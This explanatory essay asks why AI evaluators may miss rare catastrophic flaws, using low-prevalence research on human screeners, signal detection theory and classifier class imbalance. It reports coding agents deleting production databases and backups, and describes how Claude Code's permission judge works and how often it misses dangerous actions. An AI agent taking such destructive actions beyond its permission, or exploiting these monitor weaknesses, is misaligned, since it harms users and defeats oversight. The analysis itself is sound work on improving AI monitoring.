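# Why AI evaluators may miss rare catastrophic flaws in mostly benign outputs

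## Hits, misses and base rates in screening

Screening means searching a large stream of mostly harmless items for the few dangerous ones. Airport officers screen luggage for weapons, and radiologists screen mammograms for tumours. AI developers now screen the output of AI systems too, and give much of that work to other AI systems. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of the targets they are looking for when those targets become rarer, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. AI evaluators may or may not have a similar weakness, but it would matter if they did, because the worst flaws in AI output are also among the rarest.

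Suppose a language model reviews the work of a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer with little supervision. Over a week, the reviewer checks several thousand actions. All but one are harmless, such as reading files, editing code, running tests and installing packages. The other deletes the company's production database, which holds its live customer records. A reviewer that approved every action would be right more than 99.9% of the time, but it would be useless because it would miss the deletion.

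Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. According to the founder, this took nine seconds and one call to the company's cloud provider. Nine months earlier, as Fortune (2025) reported, an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a "code freeze", when nobody is supposed to change anything.

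The prevalence, or base rate, is the share of checked items that contain a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts it well below 1% for both cancer screening and airport baggage checks, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. As a rough guide for AI agents, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public interface appeared irreversible. This is not a flaw rate, because even sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible, and the share of real disasters is presumably far smaller.

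### How evaluators reach a verdict

An evaluator is any person or system that checks outputs and passes, flags or scores them. AI evaluators reach verdicts in different ways, and the method affects what can cause a miss.

A *judge* is a language model that is given a prompt containing criteria and an item to check, and generates a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one example, the permission system in its coding agent, Claude Code. Before the agent runs a risky kind of command, a second model receives the user's messages, the agent's commands, and a fixed set of instructions with more than twenty rules about what to block. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations to keep the agent from persuading the judge. The judge first answers only yes or no, and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If the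 answer is to block, the judge reviews the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Anthropic calls the system a classifier, but it is a judge in the sense used here because it is a language model following a prompt.

A *trained classifier* learns from examples that people or other models have labelled harmless or harmful. It outputs a number, usually an estimated probability of harm, and its developers choose the cut-off above which it flags an item.

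A *reward model* learns from preferences. People or AI systems pick the better of two responses to the same request, and training adjusts the model until the preferred response tends to get the higher score. Developers then use the scores to train another model or to pick the best of several outputs, often without setting a cut-off. A reward model misses a dangerous output when it scores that output higher than a safe alternative.

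### Three meanings of "rare"

It is easy to take evidence about one kind of rarity for evidence about another, so the kinds need separate names.

Low prevalence means that few items are bad, such as one deletion among ten thousand separately checked actions. Dilution means that a small part of one long item is bad, such as a single destructive line in a four-thousand-line script that otherwise does its job. Class imbalance means that the training data has far more examples of one class than another. A developer might have three million ordinary commands to train a classifier on but only thirty destructive ones.

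A developer can train a classifier on a half-and-half mixture of good and bad items and then deploy it where one item in a million is bad. How developers divide the work also determines whether the problem is rarity or dilution. A database deletion is a rare item in a stream if they send each command to a judge in a separate call, but a small part of one long item if they send a whole day's log at once.

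A luggage screener remembers a morning of harmless bags, but an AI judge that starts afresh on every call has no record of the thousand items it has just passed. If the low prevalence of flaws affects its verdicts, it must do so in some other way, such as through a line in the prompt about how unusual real problems are, or through expectations the model picked up in training.

### Signal detection theory

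An evaluator can miss a target because it cannot distinguish the target from harmless items, or because it requires too much evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate these two failures.

The theory assumes that every item produces some amount of evidence on a single scale. For the coding agent's judge, that scale is suspicion. Reading a file produces almost none and deleting a database produces a lot. On a graph of suspicion levels, the harmless actions form a hump at the low end and the dangerous actions form another further up. The humps overlap because some harmless actions look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. Anthropic's log of incidents includes an example. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server. The user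 may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but if they meant the server, the same command would have been fine.

The criterion is the point on the scale above which the evaluator flags an item. *Beyond detection rate* gives the usual names for the four possible outcomes. Flagging a target is a hit, and passing one is a miss. Flagging a harmless item is a false alarm, and passing one is a correct rejection. The hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of targets that the evaluator flags. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate.

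Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two humps. In the simplest version of the theory, which Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, lay out, both humps are normal curves with the same spread, and d' counts the standard deviations between them. A d' of zero means that the humps coincide and the evaluator is guessing. Nobody can observe the humps directly, but researchers can work back to d' from an evaluator's record, with a formula that *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains:

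d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. An evaluator that flags 89% of targets and 11% of harmless items has z values of about 1.25 and −1.25, so its d' is 2.5.

Raising the criterion produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. This trade-off is unavoidable while d' is constant. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, state without qualification that an evaluator cannot reduce its misses without producing more false alarms.

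Claude Code's judge shows both quantities moving. Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The quick yes-or-no stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. With the reasoning stage added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. On the equal-spread assumption, those rates work out at a d' of about 2.9 for the quick stage and 3.6 for the whole system. So the written reasoning made the judge better at telling the two kinds of action apart. It also raised the criterion, and that is why the misses went up despite the better discrimination. (Fifty-two cases is a small sample for estimating a miss rate, so these are rough figures.)

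### The best criterion depends on prevalence and cost

Lynn and colleagues give an equation for the expected value of any criterion, which weights the payoff of each of the four outcomes by its probability. If correct verdicts have a payoff of zero, only misses and false alarms matter, and the best rule follows in a few steps.

Write p for the prevalence. The evaluator sees an item that produces a certain amount of evidence. If it passes the item, the expected cost is proportional to p, times the likelihood that a target would produce that evidence, times the cost of a miss. If it flags the item, the expected cost is proportional to 1 − p, times the likelihood that a harmless item would produce that evidence, times the cost of a false alarm. It should flag whenever passing would cost more. Rearranged, that means flagging when

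likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the item is a target than if it is harmless. The term (1 − p)/p is the odds against a target before anyone has looked at the item. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the rule is to flag an item only when it is more likely to be a target than harmless.

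Suppose an evaluator has a d' of 2.5 and the two errors are equally bad. At 50% prevalence, the required likelihood ratio is 1, so the criterion sits halfway between the average harmless item and the average target, and the evaluator misses about 11% of targets. At 1% prevalence, the odds against a target are 99 to 1, so the evaluator should flag an item only if the evidence is more than 99 times likelier to come from a target than from a harmless item. That puts the criterion at d'/2 + ln(99)/d', or about 3.09 standard deviations above the average harmless item. The average target is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average harmless item, so it falls below the criterion. The evaluator now misses about 72% of targets, even though its ability to tell them from harmless items has not changed.

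The table compares both criteria with an evaluator that never flags anything, using 10,000 outputs of which 100 are flawed. In the last column, each miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm.

| Criterion | Flaws found | False alarms | Total errors | Cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for 50% prevalence | 89 | 1,046 | 1,057 | about 2,100 |
| Best for 1% prevalence | 28 | 10 | 82 | about 7,200 |
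| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 9,900 |

The criterion that misses 72 flaws is much more accurate than the one that finds 89, and even flagging nothing is more accurate than the latter. The most accurate criterion for this evaluator misses a larger share of targets at lower prevalence, about 93% when one output in 1,000 is a target and more than 99% when one in 10,000 is. Higher sensitivity helps considerably. At 1% prevalence, an evaluator with a d' of 3.5 would miss about a third of targets. But an evaluator built or trained only for accuracy will let most rare flaws through, because doing so maximizes its accuracy.

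The rarity of flaws no longer justifies a stricter criterion when a miss is catastrophic. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the harm ratio cancels the 99-to-1 odds against a flaw, the required likelihood ratio returns to 1, and the criterion that suited 50% prevalence is right again. A factor of 99 is modest for a deleted database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates deleting rows from a production database 7 on a ten-point scale of harm. A false alarm in Claude Code usually leads to just one retry, in which the agent looks for a safer way to do the job.

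The same logic applies to the judge's second stage, in which it reasons about the action. Suppose that one in every 1,000 actions reaching the judge were dangerous (nobody has published the real figure). Per 1,000 actions, the second stage would spare users about 81 false alarms but let through an average of about 0.1 more dangerous actions. That is worthwhile only if a missed dangerous action does less harm than roughly 780 false alarms.

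False alarms can take up a lot of time and attention, though, when people have to check them. Of the 1,135 outputs that the more lenient criterion flags in the table, only 89 are flawed, so reviewers must also check 1,046 that are not. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic had an outside research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Every session had one planted command, so the study cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of tedium or fatigue. Still, the results suggest that sending doubtful cases to a human is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

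This arithmetic doesn't show that any real evaluator changes its criterion when targets become rare. If Claude Code's judge has a fixed criterion, it will miss about 17% of comparable dangerous actions whether they make up a tenth of the stream or a millionth. A larger share of its flags would be wrong at the lower prevalence, but that follows from the base rate alone. A low-prevalence effect is a rise in the miss rate for the same targets when they become rarer. Koß and colleagues note that people tend to shift their criterion when the odds change, though often by less than is optimal.

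An AI evaluator might miss rare catastrophic flaws for three reasons. First, a long run of harmless items, or the expectation of one, may raise the evaluator's criterion for flagging, so that it passes flaws it would have flagged in a balanced stream. Second, an evaluator trained on very few bad examples may recognise flaws poorly or demand too much evidence for them, however common they are in the items it later judges. Third, the misses may have other causes and would be just as frequent if half the items were bad. For example, a judge may recognise a destructive command but take a vague remark from the user as permission to run it.

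## The case that rarity itself makes people miss targets

The evidence that rarity can change an evaluator's behavior comes from experiments on people. In the 1960s the psychologists Colquhoun and Baddeley had volunteers watch a long series of displays of circles and respond whenever one circle was slightly larger than the rest. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) report in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* that the volunteers missed a higher proportion of the larger circles when fewer displays contained one. But each display changed automatically after a set time, so a volunteer whose attention briefly drifted could miss a circle without having judged it.

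The 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner avoided that problem by letting people look for as long as they wanted. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage, pressed one key if they saw a target and another if they didn't, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They still missed 30% of targets when 1% of the pictures contained one, compared with 7% when half did.

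Later experiments used more realistic pictures. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, describe one from 2007 in which Wolfe and colleagues had people look for guns and knives in simulated baggage scans. Misses rose considerably as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, mostly because people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a weapon.

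### Evidence from professionals

Volunteers have little training and nothing at stake, so the effect might disappear in people who screen for a living. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists under invented names. They added the cases slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing that an inserted case was out of place. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%.

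The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, but argue that the ideal experiment is impossible. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal scans. They also argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the misses there.

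That is a fair reply about effort, but it leaves out the consequences of false alarms. In the clinic, flagging a healthy woman means calling her back for more tests. No one was called back in the laboratory, and a radiologist who knows that has a good reason to flag more cases there, whatever the prevalence.

A change of criterion alone also doesn't seem to explain the error rates, which imply a d' of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If the radiologists had kept the laboratory d' and only become strict enough to lower false alarms to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers. The remaining gap could come from shorter searches, another difference between the settings, or chance, since the clinic's miss rate is based on fifty cancers read once each. The study is good evidence that professionals miss cancers in routine work that they can find in a test, but weaker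 evidence about how much of the difference is due to prevalence.

Evans and colleagues also cite evidence of a prevalence effect among specialists who screen for cervical cancer. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues found that newly trained airport checkpoint screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

The most extreme figures come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of rounds of the game, in which 30 of the 78 kinds of forbidden item each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found those rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's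 frequency, which accounted for about 92% of the variation between items.

In the game, though, the rare targets were different objects from the common ones. Some may have been harder to recognise, and players had less practice with them. The game's data therefore mix the effects of unfamiliarity with any effect of rarity itself, whereas the 2005 experiment changed only how often targets appeared.

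The game does show why overall prevalence can be misleading. Mitroff and Biggs point out that one sign of breast cancer, a distortion in the tissue's structure, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, less than a tenth as often as cancer itself. A screener used to finding cancer may still hardly ever see that sign.

### Null results and hasty answers

In 2003, David Gur and colleagues tested radiologists in a laboratory and found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately they detected disease. Rarity could still have made the radiologists miss more cases, because the team measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion, from the most lenient to the strictest. The area beneath it is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0.5 for one that guesses. A radiologist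 who becomes stricter moves along the curve, with fewer false alarms and more misses, but the area stays the same.

An unchanged AUC is therefore evidence that the radiologists could still tell diseased images from healthy ones, but it reveals little about whether they had become more reluctant to report disease. Evans and colleagues note that Gur's team reanalysed the same data in 2008 and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion. The change in ratings doesn't show how many tumours they missed, so the size of any practical effect in that study is unclear. But the study is no longer strong evidence against a low-prevalence effect.

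Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, objected that people might be seeing the rare targets and then pressing the wrong key. Someone who has answered "no" fifty times in a row may press "no" again just before realising that the picture contains a hammer.

To test this, they asked twenty young adults to look for tools among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Each person saw 200 pictures with tools in 50% of them, 200 with tools in 10%, and 1,000 with tools in 2%. Only half of the volunteers could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next picture. The table gives the share of targets that each group missed.

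| Prevalence | No correction allowed | Correction allowed, before corrections | Correction allowed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People used the correction key almost entirely to correct misses, so they evidently knew about many of their mistakes. The timing of their answers fits this. In the group without a correction key, people answered about 0.23 seconds faster just before a miss than just before a hit. They slowed down immediately after a miss, even though nobody had told them they had made one. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct their answers.

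Their data don't quite support such a firm conclusion. The corrected miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. The rise was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect. False alarms in the same group fell from 0.80% at 50% prevalence to 0.03% at 2%. That could mean that people had adopted a stricter criterion, although people who rarely used the "yes" key would also press it by accident less often.

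Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe tested the correction key with realistic luggage images in 2009, and the low-prevalence effect persisted. This makes sense if the key helps only with targets that are obvious once seen. A hammer among toys and birds is easy to recognize, but a knife seen edge-on beneath a laptop may never look like a knife. A second chance to answer doesn't help someone who still thinks the bag is harmless.

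*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that forcing people to respond more slowly, which Wolfe's group tried in 2007, did not increase detection of rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people given a "speeding ticket" for answering too fast might wait before starting to search, and so gain no extra looking time.

Hasty key presses clearly produce some of the misses in fast, repetitive laboratory tasks. They are a poor explanation for radiologists' misses, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 a day, as Fleck and Mitroff themselves point out.

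### How rarity could cause misses

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence changes two separate thresholds. In their model, a screener looking for a gun in a bag attends to one object at a time and weighs the evidence that it is a gun. If the evidence exceeds the first threshold, the screener answers "yes" and stops searching. Otherwise, the screener moves on to the next object. Meanwhile, pressure to give up builds, and once it reaches the second threshold, the screener answers "no", perhaps before examining the whole bag.

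When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. An airport baggage screener may look directly at a gun and mistake it for a hairdryer, or may stop searching before reaching it.

Wolfe and Van Wert tested the simplest rival account, that people get faster at whichever answer they give most often and make mistakes because of the speed. They made targets extremely common in a simulated baggage search, where this account predicts quick "yes" answers. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), false alarms rose at 98% prevalence, but the "yes" answers did not get faster. The time people took to answer "no" changed with prevalence, as did their criterion, while sensitivity (d') stayed the same. Neither speed alone nor a single overall criterion can account for these results.

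Eye tracking can show which threshold caused a miss, because it records whether the person ever looked at the target. Becker and colleagues cite a study of targets at 10% prevalence in which people had never looked at the target in 76% of misses. In the rest, they had looked at it but failed to recognise or report it. On these figures, giving up early caused about three times as many misses as a strict criterion. The balance probably depends on the task, because CREST's *Detecting rare targets*, from a British centre for research on security threats, describes people often looking at a rare target without identifying it.

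In many models of search, people adjust how long they look before quitting when they learn that they have missed something, but real screeners seldom find that out. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, tested whether people instead go by how long they usually take to find a target. They tracked volunteers' eyes and, at times they chose, secretly introduced a target near where each volunteer was looking. The average detection time changed how long people searched before answering "no". A screener who mostly finds easy targets could therefore learn to stop too soon to find difficult ones.

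If giving up early were the main cause of the low-prevalence effect, the effect should shrink in a task that nobody can end early. Becker and colleagues (2024) tested this by having some volunteers watch 24 shapes drift continuously across a screen for 24 minutes and press a key whenever they saw the target letter. These volunteers had no key for answering "no" and no separate trials to finish. Others searched ordinary still displays. Targets appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods. People did worse overall with the moving shapes, but low prevalence hurt performance by a similar amount in both tasks.

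A follow-up experiment had people search for two targets at once, the letters T and L, with one appearing four times as often as the other. A person has only one quitting threshold for a display, so giving up early should affect both letters equally, but people still missed a larger share of the rarer letter. Using letters also helps with the doubt about the phone game, because everyone already knows what a T and an L look like.

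Becker and colleagues favour the explanation that rarity affects what attracts attention in the first place. In models of guided search, each object gets a level of activation based on how much it resembles what the person is looking for. Activation influences the order in which people inspect objects, and those with too little get no closer look. If rarity raises the activation that an object needs, or weakens the mental picture that guides the search, a person can miss a rare target in plain view without having given up early or judged it harmless. The eye-tracking result fits this account too, since a target that nobody inspected may have failed to attract attention while the search was still going on.

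None of this reflects a careful weighing of the consequences of each kind of error, which would keep the criterion low for catastrophic targets even when they are rare. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent imitated high stakes by paying people more for finding some targets than others. Unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, but when reward favored one target and prevalence favored another, prevalence had the stronger effect.

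An AI judge that starts fresh on every call can't fall into a habit of answering "no" or get used to short searches. But it could still apply a stricter criterion for reporting a target, since that requires only an expectation that targets are rare.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

In a July 2026 meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a medium-prevalence condition, with targets on 40% to 60% of trials, and a low-prevalence condition, with targets on 1% to 30%. They measured the difference with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally treat a g of 0.8 as large.

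The effect on the criterion was g = −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The negative sign means that people were stricter at low prevalence. The effect on sensitivity was g = 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which includes zero. Averaged over many tasks, people become far more reluctant to report rare targets but not measurably worse at telling them from harmless items.

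Individual tasks may still differ from that average. Caruso and colleagues calculated the range in which a new study's result would probably fall. For the criterion, the range is −3.50 to −0.10, so nearly every new experiment should find some shift towards strictness, though the shift could be very large or barely noticeable. For sensitivity, the range is −0.66 to 0.92, so there could still be real losses in some tasks.

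Professional screeners did not differ reliably from novices in these data, and neither the type of image nor the time limit made a reliable difference. Telling people after every trial whether they had been right did make a reliable difference, with a criterion shift about 0.97 larger than in studies without feedback. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of trials made no detectable difference, but all the evidence on them came from a single publication.

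Some evidence suggests that the average is too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, as one would expect if small studies with weak results tend to go unpublished. A statistical test for this pattern was significant for the criterion (p = 0.013) but not for sensitivity. Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between the experiments probably explain the pattern, and they argue that unpublished null results would be unlikely to overturn such a large effect. They have strong evidence that the effect exists, but its size is less certain, and they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. However, when a study tested the same people at both prevalences without reporting how closely their scores were related, Caruso and colleagues treated the two sets of scores as independent, which makes the effect look smaller than it is.

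The bigger gap in the evidence is at the very low prevalences that matter most in practice. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. The criterion shift grew by about 0.054 for every percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions. If this linear trend held at lower prevalences, a drop from 1% to 0.01% would hardly shift the criterion, because the difference is less than one percentage point.

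Signal detection theory predicts something very different. The best criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds that a target is present, so going from 1% to 0.01% prevalence should move the criterion about as far again as going from 50% to 1%. The phone game results are closer to this prediction, because detection varied with the logarithm of target frequency, but unfamiliar targets make those results harder to interpret. Nobody can say with much confidence how people would perform if one item in 100,000 contained a target.

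### When rarity makes people flag more

Some experiments have found the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. At first half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. As that share fell to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Similarly, when clearly threatening faces or clearly unethical research proposals became rare, people began to count milder ones as threatening or unethical. Levari and colleagues called this effect prevalence-induced concept change.

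A screener who behaved this way would find more of the rare targets and raise more false alarms. So the two findings predict opposite failures in an evaluator that checks mostly harmless items.

Lyu and colleagues, who included Levari, suspected that the results differed because the dot experiments had given people no feedback. In their main experiment, each of the 51 people analyzed judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without it. Blue dots made up half of the first 200 in each set and then, without warning, 10% of the remaining 400. When blue dots became rare, people became stricter with feedback, calling fewer dots of every shade blue, and more lenient without it. A second experiment, with shapes that varied from bumpy to rounded, produced the same reversal among people who did the no-feedback set first.

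Their explanation is that people track different things. Suppose someone misjudges a fifth of blue dots and a fifth of purple ones. If 50 of 100 dots are blue, they make ten misses and ten false alarms. If only ten are blue, they make two misses and 18 false alarms. With feedback, nearly every error message is then about a purple dot they called blue, so the natural response is to say "blue" less often.

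Without feedback, the person can't see any of those errors, but they can notice how often they say "blue", which has fallen from 50 times in 100 to 26. If they don't realise that blue dots have become rarer, they may suspect that they have become too strict and start saying "blue" more often to compensate.

Changes in criterion don't fully explain the results of these experiments. After prevalence dropped, people with feedback sometimes rejected even the bluest dots and the roundest shapes. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people were also answering too quickly, since their response times fell at low prevalence. In some conditions d' also dropped slightly, for example from 2.59 to 2.33. For catastrophic flaws, these errors matter more than the shift on borderline cases, because they show that people can miss obvious targets too.

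Experiments on other tasks support the idea that feedback matters, but removing it often doesn't fully reverse the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on matching unfamiliar faces and spotting road hazards in which the effect appeared only when people received feedback. In the road-hazard task, people without feedback were more lenient than people with it, but not by enough to count as concept change.

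Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared 80% and 20% prevalence in a search for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, 106 people showed the usual rise in misses at low prevalence. Without it, a separate group of 98 showed no reliable change in misses, but more false alarms at low prevalence. That makes sense, because what counts as a T is less a matter of opinion than what counts as "blue." Many things AI evaluators look for are more like "blue." For example, whether a command goes beyond what a user asked for is often a question of degree.

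But feedback can't be the whole explanation. Fleck and Mitroff gave their volunteers no feedback, and the miss rate without corrections still rose from 10% to 31% when targets were rare. Becker and colleagues (2024) also gave no feedback and found the effect in both moving and still displays. The mammographers in the hospital study didn't find out after each scan whether they had been right.

These people may all have expected targets to be rare, or at least not have falsely believed that they were common. Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers before every 200 pictures whether prevalence would be high, medium or low. In the first of the experiments by Becker and colleagues, each person saw only one prevalence, so nobody experienced a drop in prevalence that they might mistake for a change in their own standards. Radiologists know from years of work that few screening mammograms show cancer.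 Caruso and colleagues likewise think that feedback works by teaching people how rare targets are.

If so, feedback is only one way people acquire the expectation. A 2021 experiment by Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff found that minor differences in the opening instructions strongly affected search when people got no feedback. The expectation can also outlast the conditions that produced it. CREST describes it as building up slowly, with long experience counting for more than recent trials. In the shape experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people who had just finished the low-prevalence set with feedback kept their strict criterion in the set without feedback, even though half of the shapes were targets again at the start. They showed no concept change when targets became rare a second time.

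An AI judge usually gets no feedback on its verdicts. If it responds as people do, telling it in the prompt that real problems are rare could make it flag fewer items, while a long run of harmless items without that statement might have no effect or even make it flag more.

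## The case that classifiers miss rare classes because of their training

A classifier can learn from its training data that targets are rare, before it checks its first item. Suppose a developer labels a million commands that coding agents have run, and only a thousand of them are destructive. A classifier trained on this set may miss destructive commands because its scores reflect the low base rate, because ordinary commands dominated its training, or because a thousand examples didn't cover the many ways a command can be destructive. The fix depends on the cause, since a developer can correct for the base rate with one line of arithmetic but has to find any missing examples.

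### How class imbalance leads to misses

Most classifiers learn to estimate a probability, so they have to learn how common a class is as well as what it looks like. These two parts simply add up on the log-odds scale, which replaces a probability with the natural logarithm of its odds:

log-odds of "destructive" = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of destructive commands in the training data, and the likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence, as before. When p is one in 1,000, the last term is about −6.9, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 999 before the estimate passes 50%, the usual default cut-off. If a command is 100 times more likely to appear among destructive commands than among ordinary ones, the classifier estimates about a 9% chance that it is destructive and lets it through.

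The 9% is fine if destructive commands are as rare in deployment as they were in training. The problem is the 50% cut-off, which makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

Imbalance also affects how the classifier learns. Training reduces the average loss, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right answer. (The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.) A classifier that starts by giving every command a 50% chance of being destructive has an average loss of 0.693. If 0.1% of commands are destructive and the classifier learns only to give every command a 0.1% chance, the loss falls to about 0.008. That is about 99% of the way to zero, even though the classifier still can't distinguish destructive commands from harmless ones.

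Ordinary commands also dominate the gradients, the small pushes that each example gives to the classifier's internal weights, at the start of training. For every example that pushes the score up, 999 push it down. Training usually takes examples in small batches, and about three-quarters of batches of 256 would contain no destructive command. This dominance fades once the classifier has learned the base rate. Its scores for ordinary commands are then almost right, so each of those commands pushes very weakly, while each destructive command pushes about 1,000 times as hard.

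A network may build its features around the common class before it learns the rare one. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (Ismail, 2026) found that deep networks trained on imbalanced data at first learned only the common class. They eventually fitted the rare examples, but what they learned from those examples didn't carry over to new rare ones.

A classifier also cannot learn from examples missing from its training data. If most of the thousand destructive commands delete files, the classifier may not recognise a call to a cloud provider that wipes a database. This problem comes from the number of rare examples, whatever their ratio to common ones. Thirty destructive commands among 30,000 create the same handicap of 6.9 as 30,000 among 30 million, but the larger set is much more likely to include the unusual ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen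 and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers trace much of the difficulty of imbalanced data to factors other than the ratio, including a shortage of rare examples, small isolated subgroups, borderline cases and overlap between the classes.

### Correcting for a different base rate

A classifier trained on balanced data reports probabilities that are far too high once it checks a stream in which bad items are rare. To correct them, developers can rescale the odds:

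corrected odds = reported odds × (deployment odds ÷ training odds)

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of destructive and ordinary commands gives a command a 90% chance of being destructive, which is odds of 9 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1, so the classifier's output raises the odds by a factor of 9. If one command in 1,000 is destructive in deployment, the starting odds are 1 to 999 and the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

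The correction also works in reverse. If a classifier is trained on data in which one command in 1,000 is destructive, a command it scores at 0.9% would score 90% with a classifier trained on balanced data. A developer who reads 0.9% as "almost certainly fine" could be ignoring a strong warning. In both directions, the correction assumes that only the proportions have changed, so it no longer holds if new kinds of destructive command appear in deployment.

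*A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2017) gives a version of the correction for any number of classes, which divides the network's output for each class by that class's share of the training data. A network's raw scores, or logits, are on a logarithmic scale, so applying the correction to them means subtracting the logarithm of each share, which is called logit adjustment. With two classes, this only moves the cut-off. It doesn't change the order in which the classifier ranks items, so it can't help if the classifier gives a destructive command a lower score than an ordinary one.

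### Corrections that change the training

Developers can also deal with imbalance before or during training. Undersampling discards common examples until the classes are equal in size, and oversampling copies the rare ones. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, 2002) creates synthetic rare examples. It takes a real example, picks one of its five nearest neighbours in the rare class, and places a new point at random on the line between them.

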